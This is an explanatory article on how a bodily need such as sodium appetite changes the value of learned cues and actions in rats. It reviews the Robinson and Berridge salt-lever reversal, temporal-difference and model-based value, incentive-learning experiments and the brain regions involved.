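# How bodily needs give value to learned predictions and plans

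## Why is it puzzling that a bodily need can make a learned idea attractive?

Rats learn to avoid a metal lever that always appears just before a squirt of disgustingly salty water into their mouths. When injections then make these rats severely need salt for the first time in their lives, they go straight to the lever and nibble it, even though they have not tasted salt since the need began. Robinson and Berridge (2013) reported this reversal in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* and argued that memories of past reward cannot explain it.

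Psychologists call such a change revaluation. When the value of an outcome changes, so does the value of whatever leads to it. The need in this case is sodium appetite, a strong and largely innate drive to find and eat salt after the body loses sodium. Revaluation is common in daily life. For example, the smell of a bakery attracts a hungry person more than a full one. But the hungry person has been hungry thousands of times before and has often eaten bread while hungry, so past experience could account for the attraction. The salt case almost entirely rules out that explanation.

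The ability is useful in the wild. Robinson and Berridge mention a report of Kenyan elephants that had chewed salty rock in a volcanic cave and later followed the smell of the volcano's smoke back to the mountain. An elephant may well be born with a disposition to seek salt when it lacks sodium, but it has to learn that the smoke leads to salt. The smell attracts the elephant only if the disposition somehow combines with this knowledge.

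### Cues, actions and tests without outcomes

The lever experiment is a case of Pavlovian conditioning. An experimenter presents a cue (the conditioned stimulus), such as the lever, and follows it with an outcome (the unconditioned stimulus), such as the salty squirt, whatever the animal does in between. After enough pairings the cue produces a response by itself. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov's dogs, for example, salivated at the sound of a metronome that had come before food. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, take the defining feature to be that the cue triggers the response directly, regardless of whether the response brings the outcome about or prevents it. The salt-trained rats backed away from the lever, but the squirt came anyway. Later they gnawed the lever, although this gave them no salt. The advantage of this inflexibility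 is that evolution has already found a response that usually suits the circumstance, so the individual doesn't have to search through a huge range of possible actions.

In instrumental learning, the outcome depends on what the animal does. A rat presses a lever, a food pellet drops, and the rat presses more often. The same lever can be a cue in one experiment and something to act on in another. The difference between Pavlovian and instrumental learning matters here because in several experiments a new need changed Pavlovian responses immediately, while instrumental actions did not change until the animal had more experience.

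Experimenters usually test for revaluation in extinction, meaning they present the cue, or give access to the lever, but withhold the outcome. If salt flowed during the test, a salt-hungry rat could taste it, find it pleasant and learn within a trial or two that the lever now leads to something good. When the salt is withheld, any change in behaviour must come from what the rat had already learned together with its new bodily condition. But responding tends to fade when nothing follows the cue, so the first few presentations provide most of the evidence.

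### Reward, value and two ways of predicting

Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an animal or a machine can improve its behaviour using a reward signal. Reward, which can be positive or negative, evaluates what is happening now and trains later behaviour. Value is an estimate of how good a situation, action or plan is, including what it will lead to. When the rat sees the lever, the reward is about zero because the sight does no harm, but the value of the sight is negative because salt comes next.

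One way to estimate value is to store it. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, call this caching: the learner attaches to each situation or action a single number that sums up its long-run worth. The standard rule for learning the number is the temporal-difference update:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

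Here s is the present situation, s′ is the situation that follows it, and r is the reward received between them. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves at each update. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how heavily later events count. The term in square brackets is the prediction error, the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one.

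Suppose the salty squirt has a reward of −8, α is 0.5, and γ is 1. The trial ends with the squirt, so V(s′) is 0. The lever starts with a value of 0.

| Trial | Value of the lever before | Prediction error | Value of the lever after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −8 | −4 |
| 2 | −4 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | −6 | −2 | −7 |

Further trials would bring the value closer to −8. The rule also passes value backwards along a chain of events. If a light now came on shortly before the lever, the first trial would move the light's value from 0 to −3.5, halfway to the lever's −7, even though salt had never directly followed the light.

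When the rat first needs salt and sees the lever, the stored value is still −7. An electric shock or a bitter taste could have produced the same number, so a need for salt in particular has nothing in it to act on. During the extinction test, with no squirt and a reward of 0, the value rises from −7 to −3.5 and then to −1.75, but it never passes zero, however long the test lasts. It could become positive only after the rat had tasted salt and found it good. One squirt with a reward of +8 would raise the value from −7 to 0.5. An animal that relied on stored value alone would therefore avoid the lever when it first appeared in the new state, but the rats approached it.

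Adding the condition of the body to the description of the situation would not repair the account. "Lever while short of sodium" would then be a new situation with its own value, but an untrained value starts at zero, or near −7 if the rat generalises from the situation it knows. Neither value would make the rat hurry across the cage to chew on the metal lever.

The other way to estimate value is to work it out when it is needed, using a world model, which is learned knowledge of what follows what. A rat with such a model can predict that pressing the lever will make a pellet drop and that going to the food tray will then yield the pellet. It can chain these steps together and evaluate the outcome. Daw and colleagues describe this as a search through a branching tree of possible futures. The search takes time and memory, and errors build up as the tree gets deeper, but the estimate changes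 as soon as the value of the final outcome does.

There is good evidence that rats use both methods. In the experiments Daw and colleagues review, hungry rats typically learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets less attractive, either by feeding the rats plenty of them or by pairing them with illness, and test how much the rats press when the lever no longer delivers any. After moderate training the rats press less, as expected if they foresee the pellet. After long training with one action and one outcome, they press about as much as before, as expected if they use a cached value.

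Dayan and Berridge argue from the salt result that at least some Pavlovian predictions are not cached, although theorists had mostly assumed they were. The rats had to have learned the outcome's identity (an intense saltiness) separately from how nasty it had been. Otherwise, the change in their response could not have been specific to the lever that predicted salt. Older observations support this argument. Pigeons peck at a lit key differently depending on whether it predicts food or water, which would be odd if the key had acquired only a value.

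A rat can use a world model to search a tree of possible outcomes, but it must also estimate how good each outcome would be in its present bodily condition. In the usual account, this estimate comes from incentive learning, in which the animal experiences the outcome in the relevant bodily state and remembers how good it was. These rats had no such memory, and all their memories of intense salt were bad. Dayan and Berridge write that the tree had no leaf for "nice saltiness". Even a rat that predicted the salt perfectly should therefore have stayed by the far wall if it relied on its memories of salt.

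### The parts of the brain involved

Seven structures, or groups of structures, come up repeatedly in research on this problem.

- The cortex, the brain's outer sheet, contains much of what an animal has learned about its surroundings. Its frontal regions help to predict outcomes and their worth, and Daw and colleagues cite experiments in which damage to one of them, the prelimbic cortex, made even moderately trained rats insensitive to a change in the worth of food.
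- The striatum lies beneath the cortex and helps to select actions. Its upper outer part supports habits, while its lower part, the nucleus accumbens, has more to do with the motivation that cues arouse.
- The amygdala, a cluster of nuclei deep in the temporal lobe, takes part in linking cues to the outcomes that follow them.
- The ventral pallidum receives much of the output of the nucleus accumbens, and some of its neurons fire more strongly to a salt cue when the animal needs salt.
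- The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, monitors bodily conditions such as hunger and thirst and helps to correct them.
- The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord, and signals from the tongue enter the brain there.
- The midbrain dopamine neurons, mainly in the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, send the chemical messenger dopamine to the striatum and the frontal cortex. Their brief bursts of firing resemble the prediction error in the temporal-difference update, though Dayan and Berridge argue that dopamine also reflects predictions from a world model.

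### What has to be joined

The change from disgust to pleasure is fairly easy to explain when salt is on the tongue. Rats all have much the same taste receptors, with nerves running to much the same places, so evolution could build a circuit that makes salt taste pleasant when the body is short of sodium. But in the lever test the rat tastes nothing, and is drawn to a piece of metal that it has come to associate with salt only through its own experience.

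A rat inherits the rule that salt is good when sodium is low, but it has to learn that a particular lever means salt. The pattern of brain activity that holds this learned expectation differs from one animal to the next, so evolution could not have wired the sodium detector to it in advance. Steven Byrnes, in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (updated January 2026), places the inherited rule in the hypothalamus and brainstem and the learned expectation in the cortex, striatum and amygdala. Neither alone is enough to make the lever attractive. Experience could connect them if the rat tasted salt after the lever while short of sodium, but the rat approaches the lever before it has had that experience. So the brain must already have some mechanism that lets an inherited evaluation act on a learned prediction.

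All this depends on the need being new to the rats. Robinson and Berridge describe salt deficiency as totally novel for laboratory rats. Byrnes is less sure. The animals may have run slightly short of sodium now and then, and their ordinary feed probably tasted a little of salt, so they could have learned a weak version of the rule and generalised from it. He does not think this is the most likely explanation, and such weak learning would have to outweigh at least 50 pairings of the lever with a salt solution about three times as strong as seawater. Still, it is possible, so the word "inherited" in the statement of the puzzle remains an inference, though a well-supported one.

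An explanation has to answer three easily confused questions: what detects the need, what form the prediction takes, and where the two combine. Hormones that rise when sodium falls, and the neurons that respond to them, are part of how the need is detected. The prediction might be a sensory image of saltiness or a narrower forecast of one bodily event, but a number alone is not enough, as the example above showed.

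Evidence about where the brain detects a need, where it holds a prediction, or where it combines the two can be mistaken for evidence about all three. Dayan and Berridge cite a 1982 experiment by Wirsig and Grill in which rats still revalued what they had learned when a salt appetite came on, even though their neocortex (nearly all of the cortex) had been surgically removed. This is strong evidence that need and prediction can combine outside the neocortex, but it does not show which neurons detect the need or which of the surviving structures carried the prediction. Similarly, finding a neuron with receptors for a sodium-related hormone shows where the brain registers the shortage, but not whether a learned prediction of salt ever reaches that neuron.

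## What did the salt experiments find?

Psychologists had known since the 1960s that rats short of sodium can use what they learned about salt before they needed it. But in most of the early experiments, the salt was mild enough to drink, so the new need mainly strengthened a response the rats already made. Robinson and Berridge used a salt solution so disgusting that the rats fled the cue that predicted it, which makes their later attraction to the cue much harder to explain as an existing liking that became stronger.

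### The experiments before 2013

In 1936 Curt Richter removed the adrenal glands of rats. These glands make aldosterone, a hormone that helps the kidneys retain sodium, so the rats kept losing sodium without them. When Richter let the rats choose between water and a 1% salt solution, they drank more of the salt solution. This showed that they had an appetite for salt, but they could taste the salt throughout the experiment and could have learned that drinking it made them feel better.

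The American psychologist George Wolf and his students tried to rule out that kind of discovery. Spector (2015), in *George Wolf and Innate Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite*, describes how one student, Handal, gave sodium-depleted rats a salt solution for the first time and measured their licking. They licked vigorously within seconds, too soon to have felt any benefit, even when the solution was stronger than rats normally accept. They also licked sodium bicarbonate, but hardly touched potassium chloride or calcium chloride. The rats apparently recognised the taste of sodium as what they lacked.

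Krieckhaus and Wolf (1968) then tested rats without letting them taste salt during the test. They first trained six groups of thirsty rats to press a bar for a drink. Three groups earned solutions of different sodium salts, one earned potassium chloride, one calcium chloride and one plain water. The experimenters then depleted all six groups of sodium, let them drink as much water as they liked, and gave them a bar that delivered nothing. The rats that had earned sodium in training pressed two to three times as much as the others. Two further groups, which had earned salt water or plain water and were not short of sodium at the test, pressed no more than the depleted rats that had never earned sodium. Psychologists call this latent learning, meaning that an animal does not show what it has learned until it has a use for it.

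With the bar, it was unclear whether the rats remembered an action that produced salt or were attracted to the sight of the bar because it went with salt. Fudim (1978) used no bar and instead gave rats almond- and banana-flavoured drinks, one of which contained salt. When an injection later made the rats need sodium, they drank more of the flavour that had come with salt. To do this, they needed to have learned only that the flavour went with the taste of salt.

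Berridge and Schulkin (1989) asked whether the cue itself becomes pleasant. A rat sticks out its tongue and licks its paws when it tastes something sweet, and gapes and shakes its head when it tastes something nasty. Berridge calls the positive reactions "liking" and distinguishes them from "wanting", or incentive salience, the motivational pull of a cue or reward. As Dayan and Berridge recount, a cue for salt can become "liked" when the rat meets it again while it needs sodium.

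The cue can also be a place. Stouffer and White (2005), in *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, let rats drink salt solution in one compartment and, on alternate days, water in the one next to it. They then opened both compartments with nothing to drink in either. Rats short of sodium preferred the salt side, and normal rats preferred the water side. When they swapped the two groups' bodily states, the preferences swapped as well. So the rats' preferences depended on whether they currently lacked sodium, not simply on what they had learned.

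### Twelve rats and three levers

Robinson and Berridge saw two gaps in this work. It had not shown whether the salt cues became attractive in themselves or only signaled a possible escape from an unpleasant condition. It also had not shown whether a new need could overturn a strong learned repulsion.

The experiments used 12 female rats. Each had a small tube leading into its mouth, because rats will not usually drink a 9% salt solution voluntarily. One lever came out of the wall with a sound, such as a tone, and was followed by a squirt of this solution. A second lever, diagonally opposite and with a different sound, was followed by a squirt of 17% sugar solution. A third lever was followed by nothing. According to *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, the salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the squirt came the moment it withdrew. During training, the rats approached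 and nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with furosemide, which makes the kidneys excrete sodium, and deoxycorticosterone (DOCA), which mimics aldosterone. They tested the rats the next day. Some retellings leave out this interval. Byrnes, for example, writes that the rats changed their behaviour "almost instantly upon injection". Rowland (2023), in *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite*, reviews measurements that show why the wait was necessary. Furosemide causes nearly all of its sodium loss within one or two hours, but the rats' appetite for salt is still modest at three hours and takes about 24 hours to develop fully. "Instant" in the title of Robinson and Berridge's paper refers to the rats' first encounter with the lever while sodium-depleted.

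On that first encounter, the rats approached the salt lever at once, and within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. One rat went to the spot before the lever came out. After the lever's first appearance, all of them stayed within 8 centimetres of it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day, but that percentage exaggerates the change because they had kept away from the lever before and hardly ever pressed it. A comparison with the sugar lever, which the rats had sought out since training began, is more informative. Dayan and Berridge describe the salt lever as nearly as attractive.

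The rats approached the sugar lever as much as they had before they needed salt, and they continued to ignore the lever that predicted nothing. Near the end of the salt lever's presentations, more than 80% of the rats made "liking" movements, even though they had no salt in their mouths.

In the second half of the session, the experimenters again delivered the salt solution after the lever. The rats made 40 times as many positive mouth and paw movements to the solution as on any previous day, and fewer than half as many disgust reactions. If their attraction to the lever had depended on learning that salt now tasted good, it should have grown over these trials. It did not grow, so the rats learned nothing from tasting the salt that made the lever more attractive.

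That night the rats drank an average of 20.67 millilitres of 3% salt solution, compared with 2.67 in their normal state. The larger amount contains about 620 milligrams of salt, but a rat loses the equivalent of only about 120 milligrams after furosemide, going by the figures in Rowland's review. So the injections gave the rats an appetite for much more salt than they had likely lost, as they often do when combined with a low-sodium diet or hormones. Rodents that only go without dietary sodium for up to a week usually develop a small appetite for salt, enough to replace what they lost. It is not yet known whether this milder, natural need would also reverse a strong repulsion.

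Robinson and Berridge tested the rats once more after five days with free access to salt, again without the squirt. The rats' attraction to the lever fell sharply, even though their last experience of the 9% solution had been pleasant. How far it fell is less clear, because the main text describes a partial return to avoidance, while a figure caption describes a return to about the level before the need. The drop is evidence against a single stored value, which the pleasant trials should have raised. But it is consistent with a theory in which the rat keeps a separate value for each bodily state, because the old bad value would still apply once the need had passed. The result from the first presentation in the new state is harder for that theory to explain.

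### Activity in the brain

To see which parts of the brain were active, Robinson and Berridge used 21 other rats and measured Fos, a protein that many neurons make after a burst of activity. The first group was in the new state of need and saw the salt lever but got no salt. The second had the need but got neither the lever nor salt. The third had the need and tasted a 3% salt solution, and the fourth was in its normal state. The table compares the first group with the fourth. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two groups did not really differ. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

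| Region | Increase in Fos with need and salt lever together | p |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens, front half of the medial shell | 1,700% | 0.004 |
| Nucleus accumbens, core | large, no percentage in the text | 0.035 |
| Nucleus accumbens, rear half of the medial shell | about threefold | 0.039 |
| Ventral pallidum, front half | more than 600% | 0.006 |
| Infralimbic cortex | more than 550% | 0.021 |
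| Ventral tegmental area | more than 450% | 0.033 |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | more than 333% | 0.111 |

Activation in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the frontal cortex, did not reach significance, although the paper's summary lists it among the activated regions. The same is true of the lateral hypothalamus in the rats that had the need alone, where Fos more than tripled but the p-value was 0.162. Fos rose significantly with the need alone in two other regions, the core of the nucleus accumbens (up more than 500%) and the infralimbic cortex (up more than 250%).

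Tasting salt raised Fos less clearly than the lever did. The increases in the nucleus accumbens were significant, those in the ventral pallidum were borderline, and the apparent drops in the lateral hypothalamus and orbitofrontal cortex could easily have been due to chance. The lever was only a cue, yet it produced higher Fos readings than the salt itself in several regions. But the groups were small, and Robinson and Berridge used a weaker salt solution here than in the behavioural test.

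They conclude that the need and the cue together drive this circuit more than the need alone. The ventral tegmental area, which contains dopamine neurons, fits that conclusion best. Dayan and Berridge note that Fos there did not rise significantly in rats that had the appetite but saw no lever. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, an independent study, also found no change in Fos in the midbrain dopamine regions after furosemide alone, though it cautions that it may have missed a short-lived effect.

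However, none of the four groups, as Robinson and Berridge describe them, encountered the salt lever while their sodium levels were normal. The Fos results therefore cannot show how much of the activity the cue would have produced without a sodium deficit. They also cannot separate the effect of the cue's value from that of the vigorous approach and gnawing it triggered. Earlier recordings from the ventral pallidum help with both problems because they included the cue at normal sodium levels and used a diffuse sound that rats could not approach.

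### Could something simpler explain the reversal?

The rats continued to ignore the lever that predicted nothing, which they should have explored if their need had simply made them restless and inclined to investigate anything. Their unchanged response to the sugar lever is weaker evidence against this explanation, because they already approached it so readily that there may have been little room for an increase. Krieckhaus and Wolf's experiment provides a better comparison, because its depleted rats would all have been equally restless, but only those that had earned sodium pressed more. Thirst is also an unlikely explanation, even though furosemide removes water along with sodium, because the groups that had earned water or other salts did not press more.

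Robinson and Berridge raise the possibility that experience with the sugar lever helped the rats respond to the salt lever. The rats had learned from the sugar lever that a metal lever can be something to approach and nibble, and three quarters of them had also met a fourth lever, which signalled a sugar pellet, in a preliminary test. Perhaps this made it easier to treat the salt lever in the same way. They reply that no such attraction spread to the control lever. This is a good answer to the idea that the rats came to like levers in general, but it doesn't quite settle the matter, because the sugar and salt levers were both followed by a squirt of liquid into the mouth and the control lever was not. A rat could have generalised from the sugar lever to the salt lever on that basis. But it had learned over dozens of trials to treat the two in opposite ways, and generalisation alone does not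 explain why it stopped doing so on the day it needed salt. The sugar lever may well have shaped the form of the response, the nibbling and gnawing, without being the reason for it. Fudim's experiments with flavours and Stouffer and White's with compartments support this view, because the change they found did not depend on a lever.

Byrnes raises the possibility that the rats had already learned something about salt and need from earlier mild shortages, and none of these controls tests it. Such rats would approach the salt lever and ignore the others, as these did. Spector concedes that nobody can completely rule out earlier experience with the taste of salt in laboratory feed, but he considers it safe to assume that Wolf's rats had never tasted a pure salt solution or recovered from a deficiency by drinking one.

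An old experiment supports this explanation more than most accounts of the lever study acknowledge. Weisinger and Woods (1971), in *Aldosterone-elicited sodium appetite*, gave rats aldosterone, which normally makes them drink more salt solution even though they are not short of sodium. Rats that had had constant access to saline since birth responded this way only after they had spent some time without it. Weisinger and Woods suggested that rats normally learn, as they grow up, to associate high aldosterone with eating sodium when they are short of it. Robinson and Berridge's rats received DOCA, which mimics aldosterone, so part of their appetite could have depended on such learning.

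There are reasons to doubt that this explanation accounts for the whole effect. Weisinger and Woods's rats had no sodium shortage, and their blood sodium rose slightly, whereas furosemide causes a real loss. *Salt appetite consequent on sodium depletion in the suckling rat pup* reports that depleted pups become keener on a 3% salt solution before they are old enough to be weaned, when they have had little opportunity to learn from solid food. Rats may also have few chances to learn how good salt is when they need it, because they seem to tolerate small deficits without seeking salt. Rowland describes rats that spent six days on a low-sodium diet with salt solution freely available. They stayed slightly deficient, with signs of high aldosterone, and did not drink enough of the solution to make up the deficit.

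A direct test would be to raise rats with constant access to saline, as Weisinger and Woods did, and then run the lever experiment with furosemide. If the rats still rushed to the lever, an earlier sodium shortage is unlikely to be the reason. No such experiment seems to have been published. For now, an innate link between sodium need and the taste of salt is the better-supported explanation, but early experience might still adjust that link or even be necessary for part of it.

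Another possible explanation is that sodium deficiency feels bad and the rats went to the lever for relief. Robinson and Berridge answer that the rats treated the lever as good in itself. They gnawed it and licked their lips and paws, as rats do with food they enjoy. This makes it less plausible that the rats wanted only relief, though relief may have been part of the attraction. Even if relief were their only motive, we would still need to explain why they sought it at the lever, because these rats had never found that salt brings relief.

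### How firm is the result?

Twelve animals is a small sample, and some analyses appear to have included fewer, judging by the paper's statistical tests. The evidence for immediate approach on the first presentation was also not overwhelming (p = 0.038). The behavioural finding is still convincing because it was so consistent. Nearly every rat that had avoided the lever approached it, whether it had gone to the lever or the food dish in the preliminary test. With such a large change in nearly every animal, 12 rats are enough to show that the effect happens, but not to estimate how common exceptions are or how the effect varies with sex, strain or the severity of the need.

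The Fos measurements are weaker evidence. Several comparisons appear to rest on about seven rats across two groups, so the two regions with non-significant results might have shown a significant response in a larger sample. The paper also reports many comparisons in several regions, so one or two of the significant results could be due to chance. The percentages are especially unreliable for ranking the regions, because even a small increase is a large percentage of a low baseline count.

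As of October 2026, no other laboratory seems to have published a direct repeat of the lever experiment with the 9% solution. The general effect has much broader support, as different laboratories have obtained it with bars, flavours and places over several decades. A later place-preference experiment again found that rats spent more time on the salt side once they were short of sodium. But the evidence for the complete reversal, from fleeing a cue to gnawing it, comes mainly from Berridge and his collaborators. Their earlier paper, *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, reported a similar change with other cues and proposed a formula for it.

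## When does a new need fail to change what an animal does?

Rats that learned while hungry to earn sugar water with one action and dry food pellets with another do not prefer the sugar-water action when they first become thirsty, even though only the sugar water quenches thirst. They prefer it only if they have already drunk sugar water while thirsty. Anthony Dickinson and G. R. Dawson, who published this result in 1988 and 1989, concluded that a rat has to learn from experience how good an outcome is in each bodily state. The rats that rushed to the salt lever had no such experience, so the two findings seem to conflict.

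### Rats that had to taste the outcome first

In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (1992), Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain. For some rats the lever earned a sucrose solution and the chain earned pellets, and for others the outcomes were swapped. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and counted their lever presses in extinction. Rats that had earned sucrose with the lever pressed more than those that had earned pellets, but only if they had previously consumed both outcomes while thirsty. If the rats foresaw what the lever would produce, and if thirst directly raised the value of anything wet, the sucrose group should have pressed more even without that experience.

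That earlier experience took place without any lever or chain. According to *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, the rats occasionally received pellets and sugar water in sessions where some were hungry and others were thirsty. Both groups learned the taste of sugar water, but the rats in the hungry sessions had not drunk it while thirsty.

Dickinson and Dawson called this missing step incentive learning. In their account, a rat's choice of action depends on two separate pieces of knowledge: what the action produces, and how good that outcome is in the rat's present bodily state. The psychologist Edward Tolman had proposed a similar idea in 1949.

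Bernard Balleine found the same pattern in 1992 when he changed only how hungry the rats were. Rats that had learned to press for pellets while hungry kept pressing just as much after he let them eat their fill, unless they had previously eaten the pellets when full. Lopez and colleagues then tried changes in thirst. They let two groups of eight rats drink a flavoured sugar or starch solution, one group while thirsty and the other while sated with water. They then trained all the rats to press for the solution while thirsty and tested them in extinction.

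| Bodily state when the rats first drank the solution | Bodily state at the test | Presses at the test, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Sated | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Sated | 107% |
| Sated | Sated | 40% |

The rats in the third row no longer needed water, but they pressed at least as much as the thirsty rats. Only the rats in the last row, which had drunk the solution while sated and were sated again, pressed reliably less than the others. The rats in the second row had also drunk the solution while sated, but they pressed normally when thirsty, so the experience had lowered the solution's value only for the sated state.

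To check whether satiation had made the solution less attractive to the rats in the third row, Lopez and colleagues let the lever deliver it again. Relative to their last training session, both sated groups now pressed less than both thirsty groups, although the difference in the raw number of presses was not significant. Satiation had made the solution less attractive, but the inexperienced rats did not act on this until they tasted the solution again.

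A second experiment tested whether the rats were using knowledge of a particular action. Each of 24 rats earned one solution with a lever and another with a chain. Each had previously drunk one solution while thirsty and the other while sated. When tested sated, they performed less of the action that had earned the solution they had drunk while sated. The cage had been paired with both solutions equally often, so it could not have caused this difference.

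The result also holds when the need increases. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, trained rats that had plenty of water and then made some of them thirsty. Thirst raised their pressing only if they had drunk the solution while thirsty before. Hendersen and Graham (1979) found something similar with heat. Their rats learned to avoid a heat lamp in a hot room and kept avoiding it in a cold one, where its warmth should have been welcome. They stopped only after they had felt the lamp in the cold.

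### The lever and the food flap

In Balleine's 1992 experiment, a change in hunger also affected how often rats opened the flap over the food tray, without any incentive learning. To get a pellet, a rat had to press a lever, walk to the tray and push the flap open. Rats that had trained hungry and were now full still pressed the lever often but seldom opened the flap. Rats that had trained full and were now hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often.

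The change in hunger altered one step of the sequence but not the step before it. Within a single session, the same rat thus seemed to know what a pellet was now worth at the later step but not at the earlier one.

The flap might have smelled of food, as Byrnes points out, and a smell could affect a hungry rat directly. In 1995 Balleine and three colleagues tested the effect of position more carefully. When they removed the flap, lever pressing became directly sensitive to the change in hunger. They then trained rats without a flap to earn a pellet by performing two actions in order, either pressing a lever and then pulling a chain or the reverse. Once the rats were full, they performed the second action less but the first just as much. The rats reduced the first action only after they had eaten pellets while full. Because either action could come first, a smell or some peculiarity of levers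 is unlikely to explain the result.

Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, found the same result with illness instead of a bodily need. Sixteen thirsty rats performed two actions in sequence to get sucrose. Half received an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, right after the session, and the other half received it six hours later, too late to connect the nausea with the sucrose. In a test without sucrose the next day, both groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats injected immediately performed the second less often. In a follow-up with 16 more rats, tasting the sucrose again after the illness reduced the first action as well.

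These findings help explain a disagreement between laboratories. Robert Rescorla reported in the early 1990s that rats performed an action less often after a single pairing of its outcome with illness, without tasting the outcome again. His apparatus had no flap to push, so pressing the lever or pulling the chain was the last action before the food.

It is less clear why the last step is different. Balleine and colleagues favor the explanation that the last action gets extra support from Pavlovian learning. The rat sees the last lever just before the food arrives, so the sight of it becomes a cue for food and makes the rat readier to press. Illness or a full stomach removes that support at once, while the first action depends on the remembered value of the outcome. They cite an experiment in which a separately trained food cue increased the second action of a chain but not the first. Alternatively,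 the rat may have a vaguer idea of the outcome when it is further away. Balleine and colleagues object that tasting the outcome again changes the first action, though it should not make that idea any clearer.

Drug experiments also suggest two processes. In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011) gave rats flupenthixol, which blocks dopamine receptors. A food cue then no longer increased the rats' approach to the food or their work for it. Incentive learning did not depend on dopamine in the same way.

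Byrnes offers another explanation. He thinks the brain's forecasts of particular bodily events, such as an imminent salty taste, fade quickly when a delay, distraction or extra step comes before the outcome. A more general forecast of how well things are going can be made longer before the outcome, but the animal has to learn from experience what a new need makes good before this forecast reflects it. He expects the two kinds of forecast to differ in degree.

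Time alone cannot explain when a new need fails to change behaviour. In the 2005 experiment, the first action resisted change and the second did not, even though the rats were most likely to perform the second within two seconds of the first. The salt lever appeared eight seconds before the squirt of salt, yet the rats still approached it at once. Byrnes argues that the lever was still there when the salt arrived, and that the rats generalised from that moment to the lever's first appearance. This is reasonable, but it means that whether a cue counts as near the outcome depends on what comes between them, so the number of seconds alone will not predict it.

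### When dilute sugar water removes the effect

Shipley and Colwill published an apparent counterexample in 1996. They trained hungry rats to make one response for pellets and another for an 8% sucrose solution. When tested in extinction, the rats immediately preferred the sucrose response if they were thirsty, but not if they were hungry. Letting rats drink sucrose while thirsty before the test did not strengthen the preference.

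Lopez and Paredes-Olay suggest that the rats had already learned what they needed to from plain water. The rats had drunk water while thirsty many times in their home cages, and a weak sugar solution may taste much like water to them. If they generalised from water to the solution, they would already have learned to value it when thirsty. This would also explain why extra experience with sucrose made no difference.

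An explanation like this could reconcile incentive learning with almost any conflicting result, because an animal's past always contains some experience similar to the one in the experiment. In this case it has better support. Byrnes notes that Dickinson and Balleine also found an immediate change when they made the sugar water more dilute. So the strength of the solution does seem to matter, which would be hard to explain if rats could simply work out that any drink relieves thirst.

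A change from thirst to hunger is harder for the theory to explain. Dickinson and Dawson trained thirsty rats to earn a sucrose solution with one action and salt water with another. When later tested hungry, the rats immediately favoured the sucrose action, without first being given sucrose in that state. Lopez and Paredes-Olay, discussing their own results, point out that thirsty rats eat less. Dickinson and Dawson's rats may therefore have been a little hungry during training, and could have learned then that sucrose was good food. This explanation is plausible, but without a measure of how hungry the rats were, it is more a way to save the theory than evidence for it.

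### A need for salt can act through the setting

In Krieckhaus and Wolf's experiment, sodium-depleted rats pressed a bar more if it had once produced sodium. Dickinson and Nicholas showed in 1983 that the rats were probably not remembering what the bar did and pressing it to get salt.

The experimenters separated receiving salt in the cage from receiving it by pressing the lever, which normally go together. In Byrnes's simplified version of the design, one group got salt water by pressing the lever, while plain water came from time to time whatever they did. The other group got plain water by pressing, and the salt water came by itself. Both groups received salt equally often in the same cage. The experimenters then made the rats short of sodium and tested them in extinction.

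The two groups pressed equally. If the rats had foreseen the result of pressing, only the group whose lever had produced salt would have had a reason to press more. The rats did press more when they needed sodium, and more still if they had received more salt during training. Dickinson tested this again in 1986 and also found that it made no difference whether the lever had produced the salt.

The two groups had learned different things about the lever but much the same thing about the cage. Since the need affected both groups equally, it most likely acted through what they had learned about the cage. A sodium-depleted rat becomes eager in a place where salt used to arrive, and pressing the lever is one of the few things it can do there. Byrnes describes the lever as an outlet for this general motivation. Krieckhaus and Wolf's result fits the same explanation, because the rats that had earned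 other salts or water had never tasted a sodium solution in the cage.

The argument rests on the absence of a difference between groups, so a small contribution from knowledge of the lever could have gone unnoticed. Two further experiments make a large contribution unlikely. Thirsty rats earned either a sodium or a potassium solution on one of two schedules. A ratio schedule delivers the solution after a certain number of presses, so faster pressing earns more. An interval schedule delivers it for the first press after some time has passed, so faster pressing earns little extra. Earlier work had found that pairing an outcome with illness did not reduce pressing after training on an interval schedule, as if the rats no longer had the outcome in mind when they pressed. But sodium need made rats trained with sodium press more than rats trained with potassium, and the effect was equal after both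 schedules. The effect of sodium need therefore does not seem to require knowledge of what pressing the lever produces.

The effect was also short-lived. Sodium-trained rats pressed faster than potassium-trained rats one day after training ended, but the difference was gone after eight days.

### Habit as a different cause of failure

A rat may also fail to adjust because long training has turned lever pressing into a habit, which can persist even after the rat has had every chance to learn that the food is no longer good. This is easy to confuse with a lack of incentive learning, because in both cases the rat keeps pressing for something it no longer needs. Letting the rat taste the food in its new state distinguishes the two, because this changes its behaviour if it only lacked experience but makes little or no difference if it has a habit. *Motivational control after extended instrumental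 training* found both effects in one set of experiments. It first confirmed that rats trained while hungry kept pressing after a full meal unless they had already eaten the pellets when full. How much that experience reduced their pressing then depended on how much training they had received.

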